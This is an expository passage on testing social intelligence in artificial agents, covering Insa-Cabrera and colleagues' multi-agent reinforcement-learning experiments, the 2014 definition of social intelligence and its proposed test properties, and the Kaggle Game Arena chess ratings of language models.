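Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test had failed to put people and machines on a common scale, not that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university lecturer. They gave several reasons. The environments were small enough for Q-learning to represent in its table. Every exercise was new, so people could not build on what they had learned in earlier ones. The researchers had also chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, so it had four billion steps of practice with this type of environment while the people had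 none.

Researchers can reasonably reject a test because its result is absurd, just as they would reject a thermometer that gave the same reading for ice and boiling water. But if they keep changing the test until people score higher, the final result is no longer evidence that people are more intelligent. The 2011 scores were absolute and came from identical exercises, so they allowed a fair comparison of performance on those exercises, though treating that performance as intelligence was doubtful.

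One suggested explanation was that the test left out social ability. Nothing in the environments reacted to the agent in any interesting way, so the researchers added other agents.

### Six agents in nine cells

The 2012 experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used 100 random environments of nine cells each. Good and Evil repeated sequences of about 100 actions on average, and they now avoided cells that other agents occupied. Six agents took part:

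- **The oracle** knew where Good would be at the next step and went there if it could. Otherwise, it chose the neighbouring cell that would hold the highest reward.
- **The follower** moved to Good's current cell if that was next to its own. Otherwise, it moved at random while trying to avoid Evil.
- **The random agent** chose every action at random.
- **Three learners** used Q-learning and two of its variants, SARSA and QV-learning. SARSA also takes the learner's next action into account when it corrects an entry, and QV-learning keeps a second table that rates situations as a whole.

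In the competitive version, agents that shared a cell divided its reward equally. In the cooperative version, every agent received the average of all the agents' rewards. In the team version, the members of each team pooled their rewards and competed against the other team.

| Agents present | Rewards | Results |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Own | Oracle highest, follower just above 0.5, random agent 0; learners close to the follower only after 10,000 steps |
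| All six | Competing | Oracle and follower lower than alone but still good; learners no better than the random agent, which fell below 0 |
| Three learners and the random agent | Competing | Learners below 0.02 after 10,000 steps |
| Three learners | Competing | Q-learning and SARSA near 0.2, QV-learning about 0.1, after 100,000 steps |
| Three learners and the random agent | Shared | Worse on average than when competing |
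| Three learners | Shared | Slightly better than when competing, especially for SARSA |
| Two Q-learning agents against two SARSA agents | Shared within teams | No significant difference between teams; in each team, one member around 0.13 and the other near 0 |

Some of the fall in the competitive scores occurs because the agents share the limited reward that Good supplies. Six equally successful agents could get at most 1/6 each, or about 0.167. The three learners' final scores of about 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 0.5, roughly what one learner earned alone, though they needed ten times as many steps to get there. An individual score of 0.2 therefore means something different with two competitors than with none.

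Splitting the reward between agents cannot explain the results with the random agent present. Three learners that each score below 0.02 collect less than 0.06 between them, so most of the positive reward went uncollected or Evil's rewards cancelled it out. The run without the random agent was also ten times as long, so the final scores alone are not enough to tell how much of the difference between 0.02 and 0.2 is due to the random agent and how much to the length of the run.

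When all six agents competed, the random agent scored below 0 because better agents took most of the positive rewards and left the negative ones. The environment was no longer balanced, so an agent that scored exactly 0 against these competitors would be doing better than chance. A tester could measure a new baseline by running a random agent in each line-up, but that baseline would change with the line-up.

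Sharing rewards made learning harder in a different way. If a learner makes a good move while two others run into Evil, the average reward falls and the learner lowers its estimate of that move's value. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues use this to explain why the three learners did worse under shared rewards than in competition when the random agent was present. Without the random agent, they did slightly better under shared rewards, possibly because agents with a common reward gain nothing by crowding into the same cell.

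The researchers listed the better result in each team first, which produces a gap between teammates even when the two agents are identical, as long as their results vary by chance. The experiment therefore does not show that one agent in each team took on a supporting role, and the researchers say that the weaker agent's role is unclear.

They also looked at whether complex environments were still harder. To estimate complexity, they compressed a description of the cells and of Good and Evil's movements and measured the length of the result. In the 2011 comparison, a similar measure based on the movements alone correlated at −0.44 with Q-learning's rewards and −0.26 with people's. With several learners present, complexity was still somewhat related to the scores, and Q-learning and SARSA did very well in the simplest environments. But the same environment could be easy or hard depending on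 which other agents were in it, so its own complexity no longer predicted difficulty well. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that other agents add their own difficulty to that of the environment.

### Social difficulty or bigger tables

The learners may have failed because their tables grew too large, which has little to do with social interaction. They treated every arrangement of agents as a separate situation, so each extra agent multiplied the size of the tables.

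A single agent can be in any of nine cells, and Good and Evil occupy two different cells, so a rough count gives 9 × 9 × 8 = 648 arrangements. Each additional agent multiplies that number by nine.

| Agents present besides Good and Evil | Possible arrangements | Steps in the run | Average visits per arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | 648 | 10,000 | 15 |
| Three learners | 52,488 | 100,000 | 1.9 |
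| Three learners and the random agent | 472,392 | 10,000 | 0.02 |

With all six agents, there are more than 38 million arrangements. The average number of visits falls in the same order as the scores. In the run with the random agent, a learner could visit at most about 2% of the arrangements, and it had to try several actions in each before its table became useful.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues give the same explanation, and they removed agents partly to check it. But removing an agent both shrinks the table and takes away a competitor, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. A better control would add something that changes at random but collects no rewards, such as a lamp with nine colours, which would enlarge the table exactly as much as another agent does. If the learners also collapsed with the lamp, their failure would not be due to competition.

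The follower's results support the objection. Its rule ignores every other agent except Good and Evil, and it has no table. It still did far better than the learners in the six-agent competition and picked up almost all the reward that the oracle lost. So an agent could do well in this "social" test without any ability to predict, influence or cooperate with others.

The choice of learners also matters. The researchers had tuned them on the test for single agents, so their settings may have been poorly suited to tests with other agents. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, in *On Measuring Social Intelligence*, a shorter account covering four of the six agents, say that algorithms that generalise between similar situations might do better. Such an algorithm could learn that the random agent's position rarely matters, and treat thousands of arrangements as the same situation.

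Working out which other agents matter is arguably part of dealing with them. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues expected people to do well in these environments because they handle noise better, and proposed repeating the 2011 comparison with other agents added. People might well have beaten Q-learning in that test. But ignoring irrelevant movement is just as useful outside social settings, such as when driving in the rain, so a human lead would not have shown that social skill was what had been missing. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, acknowledge that the 2012 setting also measures other abilities.

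Despite the objection, the learners' results depended heavily on which other agents were present, whatever caused their collapse. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that adding agents turns an absolute score into a relative one, but only weak evidence that the new score measures social intelligence.

### Who grades the other agents

If scores depend on the other agents, a tester has to decide which agents to include. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues define social intelligence as the ability to perform well among other agents, but they note that those agents must have some intelligence of their own, since doing well among sea sponges would not count. The tester therefore has to test the other agents too. If that test is also social, it requires agents whose intelligence is already known, which is the circularity mentioned at the start.

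Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, tried to turn the circle into a series of steps. They start with very simple agents, let them interact, favour the ones that do well, and use the result as the company for the next stage. They named the outcome the Darwin–Wallace distribution, after the two discoverers of natural selection. At stage $i$, the probability of drawing environment $\mu$ with agents $\pi_1$ to $\pi_m$ is

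$$p_i(\mu, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) = p_E(\mu) \times \prod_{j=1}^{m} q_i(\pi_j)$$

The first factor, $p_E(\mu) = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, gives more weight to simple environments at every stage. The factors $q_i(\pi_j)$ are the agents' probabilities, which change from stage to stage. At stage 0, they are $2^{-K(\pi_j)}$, so almost all the agents are very short programs.

The agents then act in the environment and collect rewards. After each step, an agent with average reward $R$ dies with probability

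$$d = \delta\,\frac{1 - R}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small positive constants chosen by the designer. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent with a perfect average of 1 has a 1% chance of dying, an agent that averages 0 has a 26% chance, and an agent that averages −1 has a 51% chance. A new agent replaces each dead one, drawn from the distribution of the previous stage. There is also a fixed chance at every step that a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay. Agents that have merely specialised in one environment lose their advantage when this happens, and those that can cope with many environments and with each other tend to survive.

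Hernández-Orallo and colleagues left much of biological evolution out of the process to isolate the ability to adapt to others. All agents have the same "body", meaning the same possible actions and observations, and there are no genes, mutations or offspring. Without mutation, however, selection can only preserve agents that a random draw has already produced, and the initial draw hardly ever produces a long program. In a real run with a limited population, sophisticated agents might never appear.

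If a designer fixed all the settings, a score against stage 5 of the process would be absolute, because the distribution would be a mathematical object, like Hibbard's hierarchy of evaders, that no newly built agent could alter. But nobody can compute the distribution, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. The number of agents, the number of stages, the death rule and the replacement rate can also vary, and each combination gives a different definition of intelligence.

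Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore proposed a practical substitute. Testers would take existing programs, run them together, keep the best and replace the worst. The survivors, "certified" at one level, would be the other agents in the test for the next level. This resembles the frozen reference population of Tsinghua programs, but testers would build it in layers. The scores would be stable once the layers were frozen, but they would depend on which programs the testers started with.

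Certification can also go wrong. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that a highly intelligent agent may score worse at a low level than a less intelligent one. For example, an agent that expects others to act sensibly could do badly among agents that move at random. They suggest that testers could retest it at a higher level, but the testers would need a reason to retest an agent that had failed. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo later judged that deriving a practical test from the scheme was not easy.

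The 2012 experiment was partly meant to show whether such a process could work. Since even dull companions made the learners' scores fall sharply, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues argued that a single generation might already make the test much harder, and that testers might be able to measure social intelligence with companions less intelligent than the agent under test. This is hard to reconcile with their own remark about sea sponges. The random agent was no more intelligent than a sponge, and it made the test harder mainly by filling up the learners' tables. A Darwin–Wallace process needs each generation to require more social skill than the last, and a drop in scores does not show that this happens.

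### Groups as the thing being tested

In the experiments above, each agent got its own score, and the other agents were part of its environment. In *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues used a version of the same test to score whole groups. A group's score was the average of its members' scores.

They changed the environment so that agents interfered with each other much less. The cells formed a square grid whose opposite edges were joined. An agent earned 1 for being in Good's cell, 0.5 for being next to it and nothing farther away, and lost the same amounts for Evil. Agents did not have to compete for rewards because the rewards were not used up, so ten agents could stand next to Good and each receive the full 0.5.

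Most of the groups consisted of ten "local search" agents. Alone, each of these agents looked at its own cell and the eight around it and moved to the one with the highest reward, or moved at random if the rewards were equal. Some groups pooled everything their agents saw. Others held an auction at every step, in which the agent that saw the highest reward chose where everyone should go. In others, the agents copied an oracle whenever it came into view. Groups of Q-learning agents shared a single table. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs of 50 steps. The levels of uncertainty that Chmait and colleagues report correspond to grids from about 10 by 10 to 30 by 30 cells.

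| | 10 by 10 | 20 by 20 | 30 by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search agent alone | 0.337 | 0.094 | 0.042 |
| Ten, pooling what they see | 0.383 | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| Ten, led by auction | 0.374 | 0.214 | 0.144 |
| Ten, copying an oracle | 0.573 | 0.167 | 0.073 |
| Q-learning agent alone | 0.252 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| Ten Q-learning agents with one table | 0.403 | 0.087 | 0.031 |

Every group did better than a single agent of the same kind, the opposite of what happened to the learners in 2012. The Q-learning results are also relevant to the dispute about tables. In this experiment, a situation in the table consisted only of a cell and a step number, so extra agents did not make the table bigger. Ten learners with one table scored 0.403 on the smallest grid, compared with 0.252 for one learner. This is what one would expect if large tables had caused the earlier collapse, but the agents also shared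 what they learned and no longer took rewards from each other, which may also have raised the score.

These scores are absolute if the whole group counts as the agent, since no outside group can affect them. The exception is the groups that copied an oracle, an outsider whose own score did not count. Replacing the oracle with a random agent would presumably have removed their advantage. Even the order of the absolute scores depended on the size of the grid and the length of the test. Copying an oracle was the best method for local search agents on the smallest grid, but auctions and pooling information both beat it on the larger ones. On the smallest grid, local search groups led the groups of SARSA learners after 50 steps but trailed them after 300.

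Much of the benefit came from groups searching more of the grid at once. When Chmait and colleagues started every agent next to Good, the local search groups did no better than isolated agents. Groups of learners still had an advantage, so sharing a table helped them do more than find Good.

A group average also hides differences between members. In one set of trials, the researchers arranged local search agents in a hierarchy, with each agent receiving information from those below it. The agent at the top scored far above the group's average, while those at the bottom worked alone and scored poorly. All the agents used the same rule for choosing a move, so the top agent's high score came from its position. A tester who saw only the individual scores could easily have mistaken it for the most intelligent member.

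## A definition of social intelligence that names the other agents

In 2014, two years after the experiment with six agents, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo published a definition of social intelligence that requires the tester to list the other agents. They call social intelligence a "relative property" because nobody can assign it a value without specifying both the environments and the other agents.

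Under this definition, a trait counts towards social intelligence only if it improves the agent's results, so a generous or outgoing agent that earns little reward has low social intelligence. Tests for people and animals usually rely on tasks that researchers associate with social ability, such as choosing the emotion that fits a face or recognising oneself in a mirror. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo object that these tasks do not follow from any definition of social intelligence. They wanted to write the definition first and derive the test from it.

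### The formula

Each environment has a fixed number of places for agents, called slots. Noughts and crosses has two, and the robot football game RoboCup has ten in their description. The environment divides its slots into teams, and two slots belong to the same team if the agents in them always receive the same reward. Agents cannot change teams, although members of different teams may still help each other for a while.

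The same agent can appear more than once in a line-up. To test agent $\pi$, the tester puts it in slot $i$ of environment $\mu$, fills the other slots with a set of companions $c$, and measures the average reward per step that $\pi$ can expect, $R_i(\mu, c, \pi)$. In slightly simpler notation than the original, the agent's social intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} \sum_{i} \sum_{c} w_M(\mu)\, w_S(i,\mu)\, w_C(c)\, R_i(\mu, c, \pi)$$

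For every combination of environment, slot and companions, the formula multiplies the agent's expected reward by the weights $w_M$, $w_S$ and $w_C$, then adds up the results. The tester chooses the weights. If each set of weights adds up to 1, the sum is a weighted average of the expected rewards.

The tester can also give each possible companion its own weight and multiply these weights to get the weight of a line-up. For example, if beginners have a weight of 0.7 and experts 0.3, a pair of beginners has a weight of 0.49.

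Universal intelligence also sums over environments, but each environment has one agent and a weight of $2^{-K}$. The 2014 formula does not specify the weights, so it is a template for many measures.

Calculating the full sum is often impractical. With five possible companions and ten slots, there are $5^9$, or almost two million, ways to fill the other nine slots, and the tester would have to go through them all for each slot the tested agent could take. A real test therefore samples environments, slots and line-ups, and limits the number of steps.

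### Changing only the companions

Suppose a tester uses two games for two players. In the contest, the players compete, and in the joint task, they form a team. The slots are interchangeable, so the slot weights make no difference. The possible companions are a beginner and an expert, and agent P earns the following rewards:

| | With the beginner | With the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | 0.8 | −0.4 |
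| Joint task | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The two games have equal weight. P's score then depends on the companions' weights:

| Weight of beginner and expert | Contest | Joint task | Social intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.28 | 0.83 | 0.275 |

P's score is 0.2 points lower in the last row than in the first, although P and the games are the same. An agent that earned 0.35 in all four situations would rank below P in the first two rows and above it in the third.

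An expert lowers P's score as an opponent and raises it as a partner, so the two effects partly cancel out. If the joint task had more than about 63% of the weight, adding experts would raise P's overall score.

A change of company also reversed a ranking in experiments by Insa Cabrera (2016), in *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence*. One of the five agents acted at random. The other four used Q-learning and differed only in the reward they learned from:

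- **Selfish** used its own individual reward.
- **Communal** used its team's reward.
- **Merciful** used the lowest individual reward in its team.
- **Harmful** used its own reward minus the rewards of agents in other teams.

In one game, three predators had six moves to catch a prey on a small grid. When two of the predators moved at random and the prey was a Q-learning agent, the random agent was the best third predator, with a score of about 0.10. Merciful, a learning agent, scored about 0.08, and the other learners scored slightly less. Insa Cabrera explains that the prey could anticipate a predator that was chasing it, but not one that wandered at random. When the two teammates were learners instead, the random agent did worse than all four learning agents. The gaps in the first case were small, but they show that an agent with no intelligence can rank first in "social intelligence".

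### Two agents in separate mazes

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use a thought experiment to show that a score can depend on other agents without involving any social skill. Escaping a maze alone is not a social task. A tester could make it a two-agent environment by giving each agent its own copy of the maze, so that neither can see, help or obstruct the other.

The tester could then reward each agent for its own result, for the difference between the two results, or for their average. Suppose agent A gets out in 70% of its runs and the reward is the difference. A scores 0.2 if the other agent gets out in 50% of its runs and −0.2 if the other gets out in 90%. If the reward is the average, A scores 0.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

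A's score is relative in both versions. The first looks like competition and the second like cooperation, but A can only look for the exit in either case. The other agent has the same role as the norm group for a school test. The environment has two slots, so the 2014 formula applies to it and would count A's skill in mazes as social intelligence.

### What a social test should measure

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore propose several properties for judging whether a test is social. **Action dependency** measures whether an agent behaves differently in different company. The tester compares the agent's actions for every pair of different sets of companions, $c$ and $d$:

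$$AD_i(\pi) = \frac{\sum_{c \neq d} w_C(c)\, w_C(d)\, \Delta(A_c, A_d)}{\sum_{c \neq d} w_C(c)\, w_C(d)}$$

$A_c$ is the agent's sequence of actions with companions $c$, or the probabilities of the possible sequences if chance is involved. The function $\Delta$ measures how different two sequences are. In the simplest version, it is 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise.

If the tester compares the two agents' results only after they have left their mazes, action dependency is 0. But if the rewards arrive during the run, a learning agent might respond to them, which could raise the value above 0 even though neither agent can affect the other's maze. High action dependency therefore does not prove that an agent attends to its companions.

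**Reward dependency** uses the same formula with expected average rewards in place of actions. It is high in the mazes when the reward is a difference or an average, because A's reward changes with the other agent's ability. A social test needs both action dependency and reward dependency, because an agent that always makes the same move may still earn different rewards against different opponents, and an agent may respond to its companions without any effect on its reward. A related measure is the correlation between the rewards in two slots, which is 1 for teammates and −1 for opponents in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

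**Discrimination** measures how often different agents get different results. The tester can compare them in each line-up separately or compare their overall scores.

**Grading** measures whether agents can be put in order. The tester has three agents play each other in pairs. The group scores 1 if there is an order in which each agent beats all those below it, and 0 otherwise. For example, the group scores 0 if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Grading is the average score over all groups of three. A looser version allows ties.

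A high value for grading is less impressive than it looks, because three-quarters of the groups could be put in order even if the winner of each pairing were chosen at random. Three pairings without ties have eight possible outcomes, and only two of them are cycles.

**Anticipation** is meant to measure how much an agent gains by predicting others. Nobody can predict a random agent, so the formula for competition uses one as the baseline:

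$$\frac{1}{2}\left[R(\pi, \text{opponent}) - R(\pi, \text{random agent})\right]$$

To measure cooperation, the tester adds the rewards two agents earn when they play together, subtracts what each earns with a random partner, and divides by 4. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo admit that a random partner may be a poor baseline in larger teams, where one disruptive member can ruin everyone else's work.

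**Symmetry** means that results do not depend on which slot an agent occupies. It saves work because the tester can evaluate an agent in just one slot, but it is not a sign of social behaviour. With teams, symmetry requires that the teams be equal in size and that swapping teammates or whole teams leave each agent's results unchanged.

### Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Hibbard's game between a predictor and an evader is essentially the same.

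In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to stay silent or blame the other. Each gets 0.33 if both stay silent and −0.33 if they blame each other. If only one blames the other, the one who blames gets 1 and the one who stays silent gets −1. In both games, the players play many rounds and can see each other's earlier choices.

The properties depend on which agents take part, so Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo worked out the lowest and highest values each game allows, and how far a good choice of companions could raise the lowest value.

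| Property | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Action dependency | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Reward dependency | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Reward dependency with the best companions | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination within line-ups | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Grading, with or without ties | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Correlation between the players' rewards | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Anticipation in competition | −1/2 to 1/2 | −2/3 to 2/3 |
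| Anticipation in cooperation | Undefined | Undefined |
| Symmetry | No | Yes |

Many of the ranges run from 0 to 1, which reflects the importance of the companions more than the nature of the games. For example, if all the companions behave identically, action dependency and reward dependency are 0 in any game.

The prisoner's dilemma does better than matching pennies on reward dependency because a tester can choose companions that affect every agent's reward. Any agent averages at least 0.33 against a player that always stays silent and at most −0.33 against one that always blames. A tester cannot do this in matching pennies, where an agent that chooses at random averages 0 against every opponent, however intelligent. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo consider this a serious weakness, since an intelligence test should not give a random agent a respectable score.

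Matching pennies also exposes a flaw in the 2014 measure of anticipation, which counts only the opponent against which an agent gains most. Suppose one possible opponent always plays heads and another always plays tails. In either slot, a program that always plays heads wins every round against one of them and averages 0 against a random agent. It therefore gets the maximum value of 1/2 without predicting anything. Insa Cabrera later changed the formula to average over all the companions, which gives this program a value of 0 if the two opponents have equal weight. If one opponent has more weight, the program can still get a positive value in the slot where it beats that opponent.

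Anticipation in cooperation is undefined for the prisoner's dilemma because each player is a separate team. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest putting the players in one team and giving each the average reward, so that they could benefit from anticipating each other. But this removes the dilemma. The shared reward would be 0.33 if both stay silent, 0 if only one blames the other, and −0.33 if both do. Staying silent would be better whatever the partner does, so an agent would not need to anticipate its partner.

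Insa Cabrera ran a three-player version with shared rewards, in which silence was again always best for the team. Merciful and Communal scored highest, with 5.21 and 5.16 out of 7. Selfish scored 4.02, below the random agent's 4.30. When each player was a separate team, Selfish scored 2.99, close to Merciful and Communal, while the random agent fell to 2.11. Changing how players are divided into teams can therefore change a ranking too, but an agent only has to learn to stay silent to score well in the shared-reward version.

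Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo conclude that neither matching pennies nor the prisoner's dilemma is a valid test of social intelligence by itself. Matching pennies involves only competition, and programs written specially for it may beat people without any other social ability. They see more promise in the prisoner's dilemma, because it is symmetric, gives results quickly and lets players move between cooperation and conflict. However, it has no teammates to cooperate with, and an opponent that always blames forces bad results on every agent.

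### Predator-prey, Pac-Man and RoboCup

The predator-prey game adds real teams, since the three predators share their reward. The correlation between slots is 1 for each of the three pairs of predators and −1 for each of the three pairs of a predator and the prey. The average is therefore 0, even though the agents affect each other.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo consider the game good for ordering agents, because grading with ties is always at least 0.5, and at least 0.75 with well-chosen companions. Part of this value is automatic, because half of all pairs of slots contain two predators, which share a reward and so always tie.

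The main problem with the game is that once the predators coordinate well enough, the prey has no chance, and more intelligent predators cannot score any higher. In *Pac-Man*, where four ghosts chase the player through a maze, a well-coordinated team of ghosts has a similar advantage. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo accept both games as tests of low levels of social intelligence but not of high ones. They also note that points in *Pac-Man* have no upper limit, so the game would have to be changed for its scores to fit the formula.

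RoboCup does not have this ceiling, because better opponents and teammates keep making the game more demanding. But players must also predict how the ball will move, so a good result may reflect an understanding of motion. For this reason, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo reject RoboCup as a test of social intelligence. Their assessments of *Pac-Man* and RoboCup are informal estimates, because the games were too complex for the proofs they used elsewhere.

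None of the five games passed as a valid test. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo recommend designing an environment with at least two teams of two or more agents, varied spaces and no easy strategy that all intelligent agents would settle on. They also want agents to be able to restrict each other's actions, which rarely happens in the games they examined.

### Whether naming the companions helps

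One objection to the definition is that it makes the hardest part of the problem, choosing the other agents, a parameter. The formula accepts agents of any ability, so the tester still has to choose suitable ones, which brings back the circularity problem.

The objection is correct about validity. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo themselves describe the formula as a skeleton that needs a good choice of agents and environments. They suggest starting with companions that are not too smart and adjusting the companions' level as the tester learns more about the agent being tested, but leave the details open.

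Stating the parameter makes studies easier to compare. Suppose one laboratory uses 90% beginners and gives agent P a score of 0.475, while another uses 90% experts and gives it 0.275. The scores would seem to conflict if the laboratories didn't report these mixes. If they also publish P's four separate rewards, anyone can calculate its score for any other mix. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, suggest measuring social intelligence relative to a small, well-defined set of agents, because testing against every possible agent may not be feasible.

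A list of names is not always enough to define the set of other agents. One example in the 2014 paper is playing chess against the ten best players in Spain, but that group will change in a few years. Stored programs are more stable as long as they do not learn. Insa Cabrera trained all the agents in each line-up together before measuring their results, so the Selfish agent in one line-up could behave differently from the Selfish agent in another. To repeat such a study, a laboratory would need the training procedure as well as the list of agents.

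If the companions are fixed programs and the weights never change, they form a reference population like the archived Tsinghua programs, and new agents cannot affect anyone's score.

### Separating social from general ability

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo want to "subtract" the situations in which general intelligence is enough, but they have no formula for this. They point out that any environment with a physical layout also tests spatial ability, and that removing this part of the score would be very difficult. They suggest using environments varied enough that other abilities make no difference on average. This may work for a narrow skill such as navigating mazes, but an agent that learns quickly has an advantage in almost every environment, so variety would not remove the effect of general ability.

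The 2014 definition even allows environments with one slot, which contain no other agents. If all the environments have one slot, the formula measures general intelligence. Insa Cabrera later required at least two slots, but two agents in separate mazes also meet this requirement.

Insa Cabrera also applied the formula to the test with cells and the agents Good and Evil, using groups of up to three agents in six arrangements. Selfish had the highest "social intelligence", at 0.432, and Merciful the lowest of the four learners, at 0.394. Insa Cabrera attributes Selfish's high score to its ignoring the other agents, which let it learn faster, and concludes that this environment does not evaluate social behaviour. One of the six arrangements had no companions, despite the new requirement, and it accounted for about a third of Selfish's total. Without it, Selfish's score falls to 0.343, but the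 order of the five agents doesn't change.

The random agent's results in the same test show how much an agent's score can depend on the other agents. It scored about 0 alone, 0.21 when it shared rewards with one teammate and −0.08 when it competed with one opponent. It acted just as randomly in all three cases, and its teammate earned the reward they shared.

High values for action and reward dependency would not have revealed this, because they indicate that companions matter but not whether the agent deals with them skilfully. The properties also leave out communication between teammates and attempts to mislead opponents, so two games could have identical values on every property even if only one allowed players to lie.

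## Language models on chess and poker ladders

When a score depends on the other agents, a tester can treat all agents equally by having every pair play the same number of times. Kaggle Game Arena does this with large language models. Google DeepMind runs it with Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes its first three games, chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, and reports results for models available in February 2026.

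Chess and poker were chosen as tests because the opponents get stronger as the models improve. Fixed sets of questions stop separating models once most score near 100%, and their answers can leak into the training data.

### Chess ratings with the weakest model at zero

At each turn, a model receives the position and all earlier moves as text and must reply with one legal move, without a list of legal moves to choose from. After an illegal move, it is told only that the move was illegal and may try again, but it loses the game on the fourth failed attempt. Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour, which makes 2,200 games for the eleven models.

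Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results and converted the strengths to Elo points. As the anchor, they gave the lowest-rated model, DeepSeek V3.2, a rating of 0. These are the ratings of eight of the models:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rating with set openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217 to 1428 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1205 to 1405 | 1263 |
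| o3 | 1009 | 928 to 1107 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849 to 1018 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701 to 868 | 739 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425 to 603 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163 to 323 | 252 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview is rated 392 points above GPT-5.2, so the Elo formula gives it an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.98})$, or about 90%. It should take roughly 36 of the 40 points in their match. GPT-5.2 is rated 697 points above Claude Opus 4.5, so its expected score against that model is 98%.

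Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rating of 1325 is only its lead over DeepSeek V3.2, the lowest-rated model in the pool. If DeepSeek V3.2 left and the other gaps stayed the same, Claude Haiku 4.5, now at 122, would become the zero point and Gemini 3 Pro Preview would drop to 1203. DeepSeek V3.2 has no interval because its rating is 0 by definition, so any uncertainty about its strength widens the other models' intervals instead.

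The last column comes from a check on memorised openings. The models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers ran a second tournament in which each game started from one of 20 popular opening positions. The top two models swapped places, with only 10 points between them, and the other nine stayed in the same order.

### Tying the scale to chess engines

Chess federation ratings and Game Arena ratings have different zeros, so a person and a model both rated 1325 are not necessarily equally strong. To link the Game Arena ratings to something outside the pool of models, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also had the models play Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, at several reduced skill levels. They took each level's rating from CCRL (2026), a group that runs matches between chess programs, and estimated where the models fell between the levels.

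For example, suppose a model scores 75% against a level rated 1500 and 25% against a level rated 1900. A score of 75% corresponds to a lead of 191 points and a score of 25% to a deficit of 191, so both results suggest a rating of about 1700.

The researchers warn that this calibration is less reliable outside the engines' range. If a model loses all 40 games to the weakest level, its expected score is probably below 7%, which puts it at least 440 points below that level. But a gap of 600 or 1,000 points would also fit the results. The same problem arises if a model beats the strongest level every time.

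The engine ratings are themselves relative. In May 2026, CCRL calculated its list for fast games from almost two million games between 2,782 programs, with Stockfish 17.1 rated 3792. The anchor therefore connects a small pool of language models to a much larger pool of engines. This is still useful because the engines are fixed programs with long records, and their ratings do not change when a new language model joins Game Arena. The anchor does not show how a model would do against people.

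An independent ranking, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, is meant to be closer to human play. Its anchors are engines that have played thousands of games on Lichess, a chess website, and their ratings are kept fixed. Some of these engines are neural networks trained to play like people at a given level. The lowest anchor, a program that moves at random, is rated 400 only because Lichess allows no lower rating. chessbenchllm uses survey data to convert the results to the scale of the World Chess Federation (FIDE), but gives no estimate for Lichess ratings outside the survey's range of 1715 to 2500.

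On this list, Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model than those in the February tests, has an estimated Lichess rating of 2243 at its medium reasoning setting, based on 13 games, with a 95% interval of 2038 to 2449. Its estimated FIDE rating is about 2132, close to the 2200 usually associated with a chess master. chessbenchllm predicts that language models would do worse against people than these ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. The ratings cannot test this prediction because they are anchored to chess engines.

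The choice of scale also makes early results look very different from later ones. After the first Game Arena chess event, Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) gave estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. Their later ratings of 1009 and 773 are more than 600 points lower, but this does not mean they played worse. The gap between the two models can be compared across the lists, and it changed much less, from 291 points to 236. The expected score of o3 against Grok 4 is 84% on the earlier list and 80% on the later one.

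### Judging the moves instead of the results

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate every position and converted its evaluations into estimated chances of winning. Unlike a win rate, these estimates show at what stage the games were decided. The models were roughly level in the opening, and the stronger ones gradually built up an advantage in the middle of the game.

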